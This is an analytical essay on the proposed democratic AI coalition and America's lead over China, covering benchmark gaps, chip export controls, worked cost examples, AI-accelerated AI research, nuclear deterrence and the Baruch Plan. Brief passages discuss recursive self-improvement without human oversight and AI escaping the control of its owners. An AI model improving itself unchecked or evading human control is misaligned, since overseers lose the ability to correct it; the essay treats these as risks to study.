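Government evaluators found similar gaps in 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models across software, mathematics, science, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills and compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found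 that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leaders, a gap that had previously been six to ten months.

The estimates moved again in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a program that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China "has caught up". The Interconnects newsletter's *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated at least four months, with a median guess of six, and suspected that Kimi did better on benchmarks than in practical use.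 NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi was significantly worse at hacking than the newest models in joint British and American tests.

People who say that the gap has closed are often comparing scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) cites a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. A gap of that size can still amount to months of progress. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were eight points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152 on the same index, so one could fairly describe those four months as a gap of about 5%.

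In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A day later, Gul (2026) wrote in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that commentators were still arguing over whether to measure the gap in weeks or months. He thinks it may be a mistake to look for one Chinese company that overtakes the Americans, because dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models and different ones may lead in different skills. ByteDance, for example, already has one of the best video generators.

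The American lead in general ability is probably four to eight months, though it may be longer because companies hold some models back. In April, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners.

Oddly, a 25-fold gap in chip output has produced a lead of well under a year. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting round the controls. If so, stopping them could extend the lead towards the target. Another possibility is that following takes far fewer resources than leading, because the follower already knows what works, in which case better enforcement would help less. Anthropic replies that more compute also lets a company run more experiments and so find more of the ideas that others copy.

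Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu named the chip controls as a constraint in January. Anthropic treats remarks like these as confirmation, but one analyst told Semafor that the executives may have been lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, which would give them a reason to exaggerate. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese companies are short of capital as well as chips.

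### What members would get and what they would owe

Amodei described the coalition itself in June 2026, in the last part of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He gives it six "principles and operating goals":

1. Members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries.
2. They coordinate their rules on biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks, so that companies face compatible standards. Their police and intelligence agencies cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists trying to build biological weapons with AI.
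3. They share the economic benefits. If they approved medicines in similar ways, for example, AI-developed drugs could reach patients sooner. They might also help to bring the benefits to developing countries.
4. They defend one another, both with AI and against adversaries' AI. This includes producing enough drones and cyberdefences and sharing intelligence.
5. They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home.
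6. They work together on economic policy, because mass unemployment in one country can spread to others.

This is much closer to a treaty organisation than the 2024 plan, which essentially offered benefits in exchange for political support. The economic cooperation and the rules on risk and repression are new, and they make membership more demanding.

Members would have to limit whom they sell chips to, align their AI regulation and restrict what their own police do, despite the promise that they would keep full authority over their own affairs. The promise makes sense if it means that countries join voluntarily and could leave, as with any treaty. It is less reassuring to a country that badly needs the chips. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country met the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them.

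The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies", which he expects to join easily, and then expand, ideally to the whole world.

Anthropic describes the same process as a cycle in its good scenario for 2028. A large lead makes America and its allies better partners, new partners widen the market for American AI, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. The cycle could presumably also reverse, because if the lead shrinks, the coalition has less to offer and countries have less reason to accept its conditions.

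### A worked example

Suppose the coalition's AI would be worth $10 billion a year to a middle-income country with a $500 billion economy, and the country would pay $2 billion a year for it. Meeting the conditions of membership would cost another $1.5 billion a year, through lost trade with China, the policing of chip sales and the surveillance that its security services would have to give up. Membership would then be worth a net $6.5 billion a year.

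Suppose China makes a rival offer with no conditions. This is realistic, because *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so assume the country would pay $1.2 billion for Chinese AI. The Chinese models are behind, and assume that each month they are behind takes 3%, or $300 million, off the $10 billion.

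| Coalition's lead | Value of joining | Value of the Chinese offer | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $6.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 12 months | $6.5 billion | $5.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 6 months | $6.5 billion | $7.0 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 3 months | $6.5 billion | $7.9 billion | −$1.4 billion |

Joining would cost the country a fixed $2.3 billion, with $1.5 billion for the conditions and $0.8 billion for the difference in price. Each month of the lead earns back $0.3 billion, so the country breaks even at a little under eight months. On these numbers, it would join if the lead reached Anthropic's target but not if the lead were six months.

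I made these numbers up, and the result depends heavily on them. If each month of delay reduces the value by 1%, the break-even point is 23 months, and if it reduces the value by 5%, the break-even point is less than five months. A country that mostly wants translation and customer service might be near the first case, and one that fears cyberattacks might be near the second. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla report, calls the Chinese models "drastically cheaper". If they cost 80% less instead of 40%, the break-even point for the country in the example would be more than ten months.

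The coalition could persuade the country to join at a shorter lead by offering benefits that do not depend on better models. If the country valued a promise of mutual defence at $1 billion a year, it would join at a lead of a little over four months. The coalition could also ask less of members, although conditions such as the ban on AI repression are much of the reason for having a coalition.

A more awkward problem is that the example leaves out a third choice, which is to buy American models without joining. American companies sell their models in most of the world, and a country that can buy them this way gets the benefits and avoids the conditions. To make membership attractive, the coalition would have to withhold something from non-members. Amodei would let even authoritarian countries have the scientific and medical benefits, a position he had already taken in a footnote to the DeepSeek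 essay, so the coalition would have to withhold mostly chips and military help.

Chips may well be a better inducement than models. A country that prefers Chinese models still needs chips to run them, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs many. China has few to spare. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. He calculated that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Even if the coalition lost its lead in models, it could still have something others need, as long as it controlled who got the chips.

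### Do the controls help China to become self-sufficient?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers have learned to do more with less compute. The controls also give Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia.

There is plenty of evidence for this in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips while the government pushes data centres to use them. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the Financial Times, estimates that Huawei's AI chip sales will grow by at least 60% this year, to perhaps $12 billion. Gul reports that in June the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model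 trained entirely on Chinese chips, and that by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. Events in 2026 support this. In May, according to the news site Forkast, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled awaiting clearance from China's own regulators. McGuire thinks that Beijing's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was a negotiating tactic. But if Beijing also wants to protect its chip makers, it will protect them whether or not Washington offers to sell.

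Huawei's sales are rising, but its share of computing power is tiny. Chinese companies can buy everything it makes and still be short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Chinese-made ones probably won't be ready until after 2030.

The export controls seem to hold China back, perhaps until the end of the decade. If powerful AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, that may be long enough for the coalition to gain its lead. If it arrives in the late 2030s, China could have its own supply chain by then, and the United States would have lost both its leverage and a large market.

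### Would Washington rather sell?

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of the H200, which was far more powerful than any AI chip the United States had previously approved for China. McGuire says this was partly because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a real competitor. On this view, American companies should sell widely so that the world, including China, keeps using American technology. Nvidia also has a large financial interest in these sales, since it earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

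McGuire replies that Huawei is falling behind, and that selling Nvidia's chips to China would solve the problem for Huawei's customers. Three million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, but they would probably give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. He also notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, which suggests that not selling to China would cost the company less than it might seem.

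Amodei criticises the instinct to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" as if AI were an ordinary export. Yet in a paper a month earlier, Anthropic urged the administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. The two positions are consistent if America sells to friendly countries and refuses to sell to China. The H200 decision showed how hard it is to keep to that policy when officials think of AI mainly in terms of market share.

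Amodei wants Congress to strengthen export controls on chips. In June he said that the controls needed to be "expanded, tightened, and coordinated" with other countries, and he called two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". Congress had not passed either bill at that point, and the administration had approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips only the month before. A bill against distillation met less opposition, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously. One likely reason is that American companies don't lose sales when Chinese firms are stopped from copying their models.

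### Would the allies go along?

The controls depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the record so far is mixed. McGuire writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a chip, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI describes a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 that found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Much of China's progress in AI chips therefore came from factories in countries that would be among the coalition's first members.

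This does not show that allied governments deliberately ignored the problem, and Huawei has been using up the stockpile. But allies also have reasons to doubt Washington. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the AI Diffusion Framework, a late Biden administration rule that tried to regulate global access to compute. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, and seven months later it decided to allow H200 sales to China. A Dutch or Japanese minister whose companies had given up Chinese business at America's request could reasonably ask why they should continue.

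Amodei proposes that allied democracies pass similar measures of their own and that members get chips and defence in return. Governments would probably trust rules they had helped write more than rules from Washington. But the calculation in the worked example still applies to them, and the conditions would be unusually costly for a country like the Netherlands, because its most important technology company would be giving up some of its customers. The coalition needs such countries more than the middle-income country in the example, so it would have to offer them more.

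## Could a lead in AI become a decisive advantage?

Amodei's argument depends on a lead in AI being worth far more than a lead in most other technologies. The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. Bostrom says a project has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, since even the United States, which has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades, cannot dominate Russia or China. Bostrom thought that whether a project gained such an advantage would depend mostly on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably finish before any other got started. If it took decades, several projects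 would probably stay close together.

Amodei fears something close to this. In January he asked whether a dictator or a rogue company could use AI to gain "decisive or dominant power" over the whole world. He wants less than this for the coalition, which would only have to be strong enough to defend itself and contain autocracies. But the fear and the hope both depend on the same three claims, and each could be true without the next:

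- One side has better AI models than the other.
- That lead grows by itself, because better models help to build still better ones.
- The side with the better models can turn them into military dominance.

Some writers go straight from the first claim on this list to the last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates the claims. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Their paper describes a "US National Project", based on stories told by Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and lists keeping a lead over other countries as one difficulty and turning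 it into a decisive advantage as another. How a project would do the second is one of the paper's roughly 400 open research questions. They raise this doubt even though they expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything very soon.

### What does it mean to lead?

Most comparisons of American and Chinese AI use test scores, and a six-month lead on a test does not show what either country could do to the other. This is the main complaint of Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, in *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei warns that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last.

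Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and wants it to have competitive drones and cyberdefences. But Bauschard objects that Amodei goes from "China might lead" to "China could dominate" without showing the steps in between, which competitive debaters would call "an incomplete link chain".

A country can lead in cyberattack, cyberdefence, scientific discovery, robotics, autonomous weapons, manufacturing or the use of AI in its institutions, and a different country can be ahead in each. Bauschard imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles, hospitals and government offices. To find out whether a particular lead matters, Bauschard would ask whether it:

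- helps attack or defence;
- works reliably outside a benchmark;
- is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures;
- can operate at scale;
- will survive the next model release;
- affects one sector or the whole economy and military.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave it a lead of a few months, which was clearly valuable but nothing like dominance. In its first weeks with selected partners, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. But the advantage was probably short, since the best open-weight models were only months behind in hacking. The partners used the time to repair their own software, and the hard part soon became fixing flaws quickly enough.

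### Does the lead grow by itself?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which speeds up progress. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. They say that this has not happened and is not inevitable. In a weaker version that is already under way, AI does a growing share of the work and people still choose what to work on.

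Amodei worries that using AI to build better AI could give the leader a "runaway advantage". In January he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Favaro and Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they call that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could with no AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower.

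Their experimental results depended heavily on the kind of work. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97% for about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

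Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in a poor direction and asked the models for a better step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

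The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed internal surveys and data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

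Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

The people closest to the evidence still take the acceleration seriously. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI plausibly caused the change. In papers for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from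 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from before METR's study, gives a much lower figure for overall AI progress, a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.2 times, even though it puts the speedup in engineering at 1.6 times. Engineering is only part of the work people do, and improving algorithms also takes computers for experiments. Better algorithms are in turn only one source of better AI. METR's figure suggests that the effect has since grown, but the essay's reasoning still explains why faster coding does not translate directly into faster progress.

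Computer scientists call the general principle Amdahl's law. If AI did nine tenths of a job instantly and people still did the rest at their usual speed, the job would go only ten times faster. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic already has this problem because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, although he notes that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

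### Would faster progress widen the gap?

Faster American progress widens the lead only if Chinese progress speeds up less. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and for a year it advances at twice the old pace. If China stays at the old pace, the lead grows to 19 months. If China advances at 1.5 times the old pace, the gap in ability nearly doubles, but China can cover it in less than nine months because it is also moving faster. If both countries double their pace, the gap in ability stays the same, and China can cover it in three and a half months.

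China would probably speed up as well. Its companies can use their own models for research, and Anthropic says they also use American ones, which is one reason it wants to restrict access. It still expects the loop to favour the country with more chips, because that country can run more experiments and its "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

The main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would become decisive is that innovations spread. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and study one another's products, and a follower can often reach a result with far less compute than the leader needed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level with the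 least compute, which is closer to what a follower does. By that measure, the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025.

These rates give a rough idea of how far behind a country with an eleventh of the compute would be, if it trained its models with an eleventh of what the leader used. It would have to wait until the same result needed 11 times less compute. The wait in years is log 11 divided by log *r*, where *r* is the yearly saving:

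| Yearly saving in compute | Wait |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | about 16 months |
| 16-fold | about 10 months |
| 60-fold | about 7 months |

Only the slowest of these rates gives a lead within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months. Some of the savings behind the faster rates may come from distillation, which the United States might manage to restrict. Some algorithms also work much better with more compute, so a follower with less compute gains less from copying them. The main example in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its gain over the previous design was worth about 6 times more compute in small experiments and 28 times in larger ones, and the researchers extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale of the original Transformer in 2017. This helps the country with more chips, but China has enough chips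 to train large models, and the present gap of several months suggests that good ideas reach it fairly quickly.

A coalition in the lead might also choose not to let AI improve itself unchecked, which would mean giving up the fastest way to widen its lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

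### From better models to better armies

Even a large lead in AI models would have to be turned into a lead in weapons to be decisive. In June, Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million AI geniuses. Ten million could work on each of military strategy, drone production, weapons research, intelligence and general science, leaving half of them for other work. He thinks that if a nation with powerful AI faced one without it, or one three years behind, it could be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

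The gap in this comparison is larger than the two years that Amodei thought feasible in 2025. But if AI now improves twice as fast as before, an 18-month lead represents as much progress as a three-year lead used to, so the comparison may be more plausible than it looks.

The comparison also assumes that the winning army already has its weapons. The Marines had rifles, ships and radios because American industry had made them in huge numbers, and a battalion with only the designs would have lost to the swordsmen. Bauschard makes a similar point about drones, which require minerals, parts, energy, factories, trained engineers and transport to the war.

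Amodei expects AI to help with some of this, by improving drones, speeding up their manufacture and making them harder to jam. Anthropic goes further and says a government could put new AI capabilities "onto the field in weeks, not years". That seems right for software that runs on equipment an army already has. Anthropic's example is the Chinese military, which is already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government is much less likely to field a new type of drone or submarine sensor that quickly. China may also be better at producing new hardware, because of its large industrial base.

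### A worked example

If the coalition has 11 times as much compute as China, as in Anthropic's paper, and runs 100 million copies of powerful AI, China could run about 9 million copies of an equally good model. If the coalition also gets powerful AI 18 months before China and needs 12 months to design, build and field new weapons, it would have those weapons for six months before China had comparable AI.

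The rest of the table changes one assumption at a time. A minus sign means China gets comparable AI before the coalition's weapons are ready.

| Assumption | Chinese copies | Lead (months) | Time to field weapons (months) | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 9 million | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Compute advantage of 5 to 1 | 20 million | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Compute advantage of 25 to 1 | 4 million | 18 | 12 | 6 |
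| Longer lead | 9 million | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Lead of seven months, the recent average | 9 million | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| Factories take twice as long | 9 million | 18 | 24 | −6 |
| Cyberweapons that need no factories | 9 million | 18 | 1 | 17 |

The number of copies affects the months left only by making the lead longer or the design work faster. Faster design does not help much. If designing the weapons takes four of the 12 months and making them takes eight, even instant design would save only four months. The result depends on the length of the lead and the time needed for manufacturing.

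The coalition's larger number of copies would matter more if China stole the model, because the coalition's lead in months would fall to zero. It would then have only its advantage in copies, 100 million to China's 9 million. That is a big advantage in a long contest, but if China put all 9 million copies on one task, such as hiding its missiles, it would nearly match one of Amodei's teams of 10 million.

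The example understates the coalition's advantage in one way, because China would also need time to build its own weapons. If China took 12 months as well, its weapons would arrive in month 30, and the coalition would have had better ones for 18 months. If China's factories needed only six months, the coalition would have had better weapons for 12 months. Even a seven-month lead would give the coalition seven months of better weapons if both sides built equally fast. The example overstates the advantage in another way, because China would start preparing with weaker AI long before month 18.

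The coalition could therefore have a period of clear superiority under ordinary assumptions. This would be a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense only if the superiority were great enough, and lasted long enough, for the coalition to overcome a country with nuclear weapons.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with powerful AI. He writes that AI might find and strike submarines, hack the satellites that detect launches, or influence the people who operate the weapons. Each of these would threaten a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, known as second-strike capability.

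Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. Radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so hunters mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. An attacker would also have to find nearly all of them at about the same time, since a single American missile submarine can destroy many cities.

Specialists disagree about whether nuclear forces will remain hard to find and destroy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making them easier to destroy, although their detailed calculations concerned silos and mobile launchers on land. Owen Coté, who studies undersea warfare at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2019 that American missile submarines would stay very hard to find despite fears of "transparent oceans". Edward Geist of RAND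 argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could also help the side that is hiding, for example by deceiving enemy sensors. Even an AI that was brilliant at analysing sound would need a navy to build enough microphones and put them in the right places.

American early warning uses ground radars as well as launch-detection satellites, so an attacker who hacked the satellites would still have to fool the radars. Submarines at sea do not need any warning, because they can retaliate after the attack. Losing the satellites would matter most for missiles in silos, which a president might want to launch before enemy warheads arrived. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin of Stanford University warns more broadly that governments give attackers more ways in as they modernise their nuclear systems and connect more of them to computers.

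Amodei does not explain how AI would influence the people who operate nuclear weapons. The United States requires at least two people to act together to launch, so an attacker would need to affect several vetted people at once without anyone noticing. But one person's judgement can still matter, as it did in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Someone who could reliably influence such judgements would have a lot of power.

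None of the three looks easy within a few months. Amodei has two other arguments that do not require the attacker to disable anything, and past wars make them seem stronger to me. A country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda so gradually that no moment ever justified a nuclear response. Or it might attack with drones and bet that its victim would not start a nuclear war over the attack. Nuclear powers have accepted defeat in conventional wars before, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. But those wars were abroad, and a government facing the conquest of its own country would have much less to lose by using nuclear weapons.

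Amodei admits that the nuclear deterrent may still work but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. That uncertainty is a good reason for democracies to protect their nuclear forces, as he recommends, and to avoid falling far behind in AI, but it is a weaker reason to expect that a lead would let the coalition dominate China. Precautions make sense even against a mere possibility, but a coalition that planned to impose terms on China would need to be confident of finding China's missiles. China's missile submarines are generally thought to be noisier than American ones, so the coalition would have a better chance of finding them than its rivals would have of finding American submarines, but it would still risk losing cities if it missed any.

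### Is being first what matters?

A different objection is that countries gain power mostly by using a technology widely, and less by inventing it first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest as an "AI diffusion marathon", where diffusion is the spread of AI through the economy. It argues against the view, common in national security circles, that the contest is a sprint to build AGI first. On this view, the United States should have a national strategy for getting AI into use.

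The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical support for the idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it spread machine tools and the skills to use them across its industries, and that it did not need a monopoly on the inventions. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could be a year behind in models and still end up stronger.

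Anthropic partly agrees. It names four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of the models, their use at home, their use around the world, and political stability during the transition. It calls intelligence the most important, but in its bad scenario for 2028, China makes up for weaker models through wider use. Anthropic describes China's energy as abundant and cheap, which should help China use AI more widely. But Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China.

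The diffusion argument is strongest if AI remains a tool that firms need years to learn to use. It is weaker if AI can do much of the adapting itself, by rewriting a company's software or retraining its staff. Then the country with the best models might also spread them fastest. Military uses may not need much diffusion, because a government could gain from one excellent hacking system even if the rest of its economy stayed the same. I think the argument therefore works better against claims about economic power than against Amodei's fears about cyberattacks, and that its strength against his fears about drones depends on how fast factories can adapt.

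Bauschard also raises an objection that applies however fast AI spreads. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it. This is only partly fair, since Amodei says in the same essay that Chinese projects would run risks with AI control that American companies are working to prevent. But a lead in AI gives a country a decisive advantage only if its systems do what it wants, and a country that hurries to build them may have less time to make sure they do.

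Anthropic's 2028 paper describes the AI competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage" and says that calling it a "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". This is hard to reconcile with the hope in the same paper of locking in a lead that keeps growing. If there is no finish line, the coalition cannot expect a lead of a year or two to settle anything for good. It would have to keep its lead, or use the time to reach agreements that would still hold after China caught up.

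## How does it compare with older arguments for American primacy?

The United States has twice held a lead that its leaders hoped to turn into a lasting order. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the only superpower after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Some proposals from both periods resemble the entente strategy, and enough time has passed to see how they turned out.

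Some people think the strategy is a new name for primacy, the view that the United States should stay far stronger than any rival to keep the peace. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* praises Amodei's 2024 essay but calls its geopolitics "quite conventional", because almost everyone in the American elite already agreed that the country should lead in AI.

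Amodei shares the central aim of primacy, which is to keep one side well ahead. His version differs in where the power comes from, how long it might last, who owns it and what the leading side wants from its rivals.

| Proposal | Source of the lead | Who controls it | What it asks of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The only atomic bombs | The US government | Open its atomic resources to inspection and forgo the bomb |
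| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | A larger stock of nuclear material | The US government | Give some of its own material to a common agency |
| Primacy after 1991 | Wealth, armed forces and alliances | The US government | Accept American leadership |
| Concert of Democracies, 2006 | The combined strength of democracies | Many governments | Become a democracy, if it wants to join |
| Entente strategy, 2024 | Powerful AI | Mostly private companies | Stop competing with the democracies |

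### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In June, Amodei wrote that AI "resets the whole game board", as nuclear weapons did, "but potentially even more so". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants with the American atomic monopoly, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect.

The monopoly lasted from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, guesses about how soon other countries would have the bomb drove many policy choices in those years. Some of the guesses were good. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a memo of September 1944 in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, said that others could catch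 up within four years. The Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners. (Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote this history, later commented on drafts of both Amodei's 2024 essay and his June 2026 one.)

American officials seriously considered giving up their atomic monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes, at first a hawk on the bomb, came to support international control after he realised that the weapon was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. In March 1946 a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead of the others if the scheme collapsed.

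Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added terms that made it much harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then leave the process without losing much.

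The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko made an equally one-sided counteroffer. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

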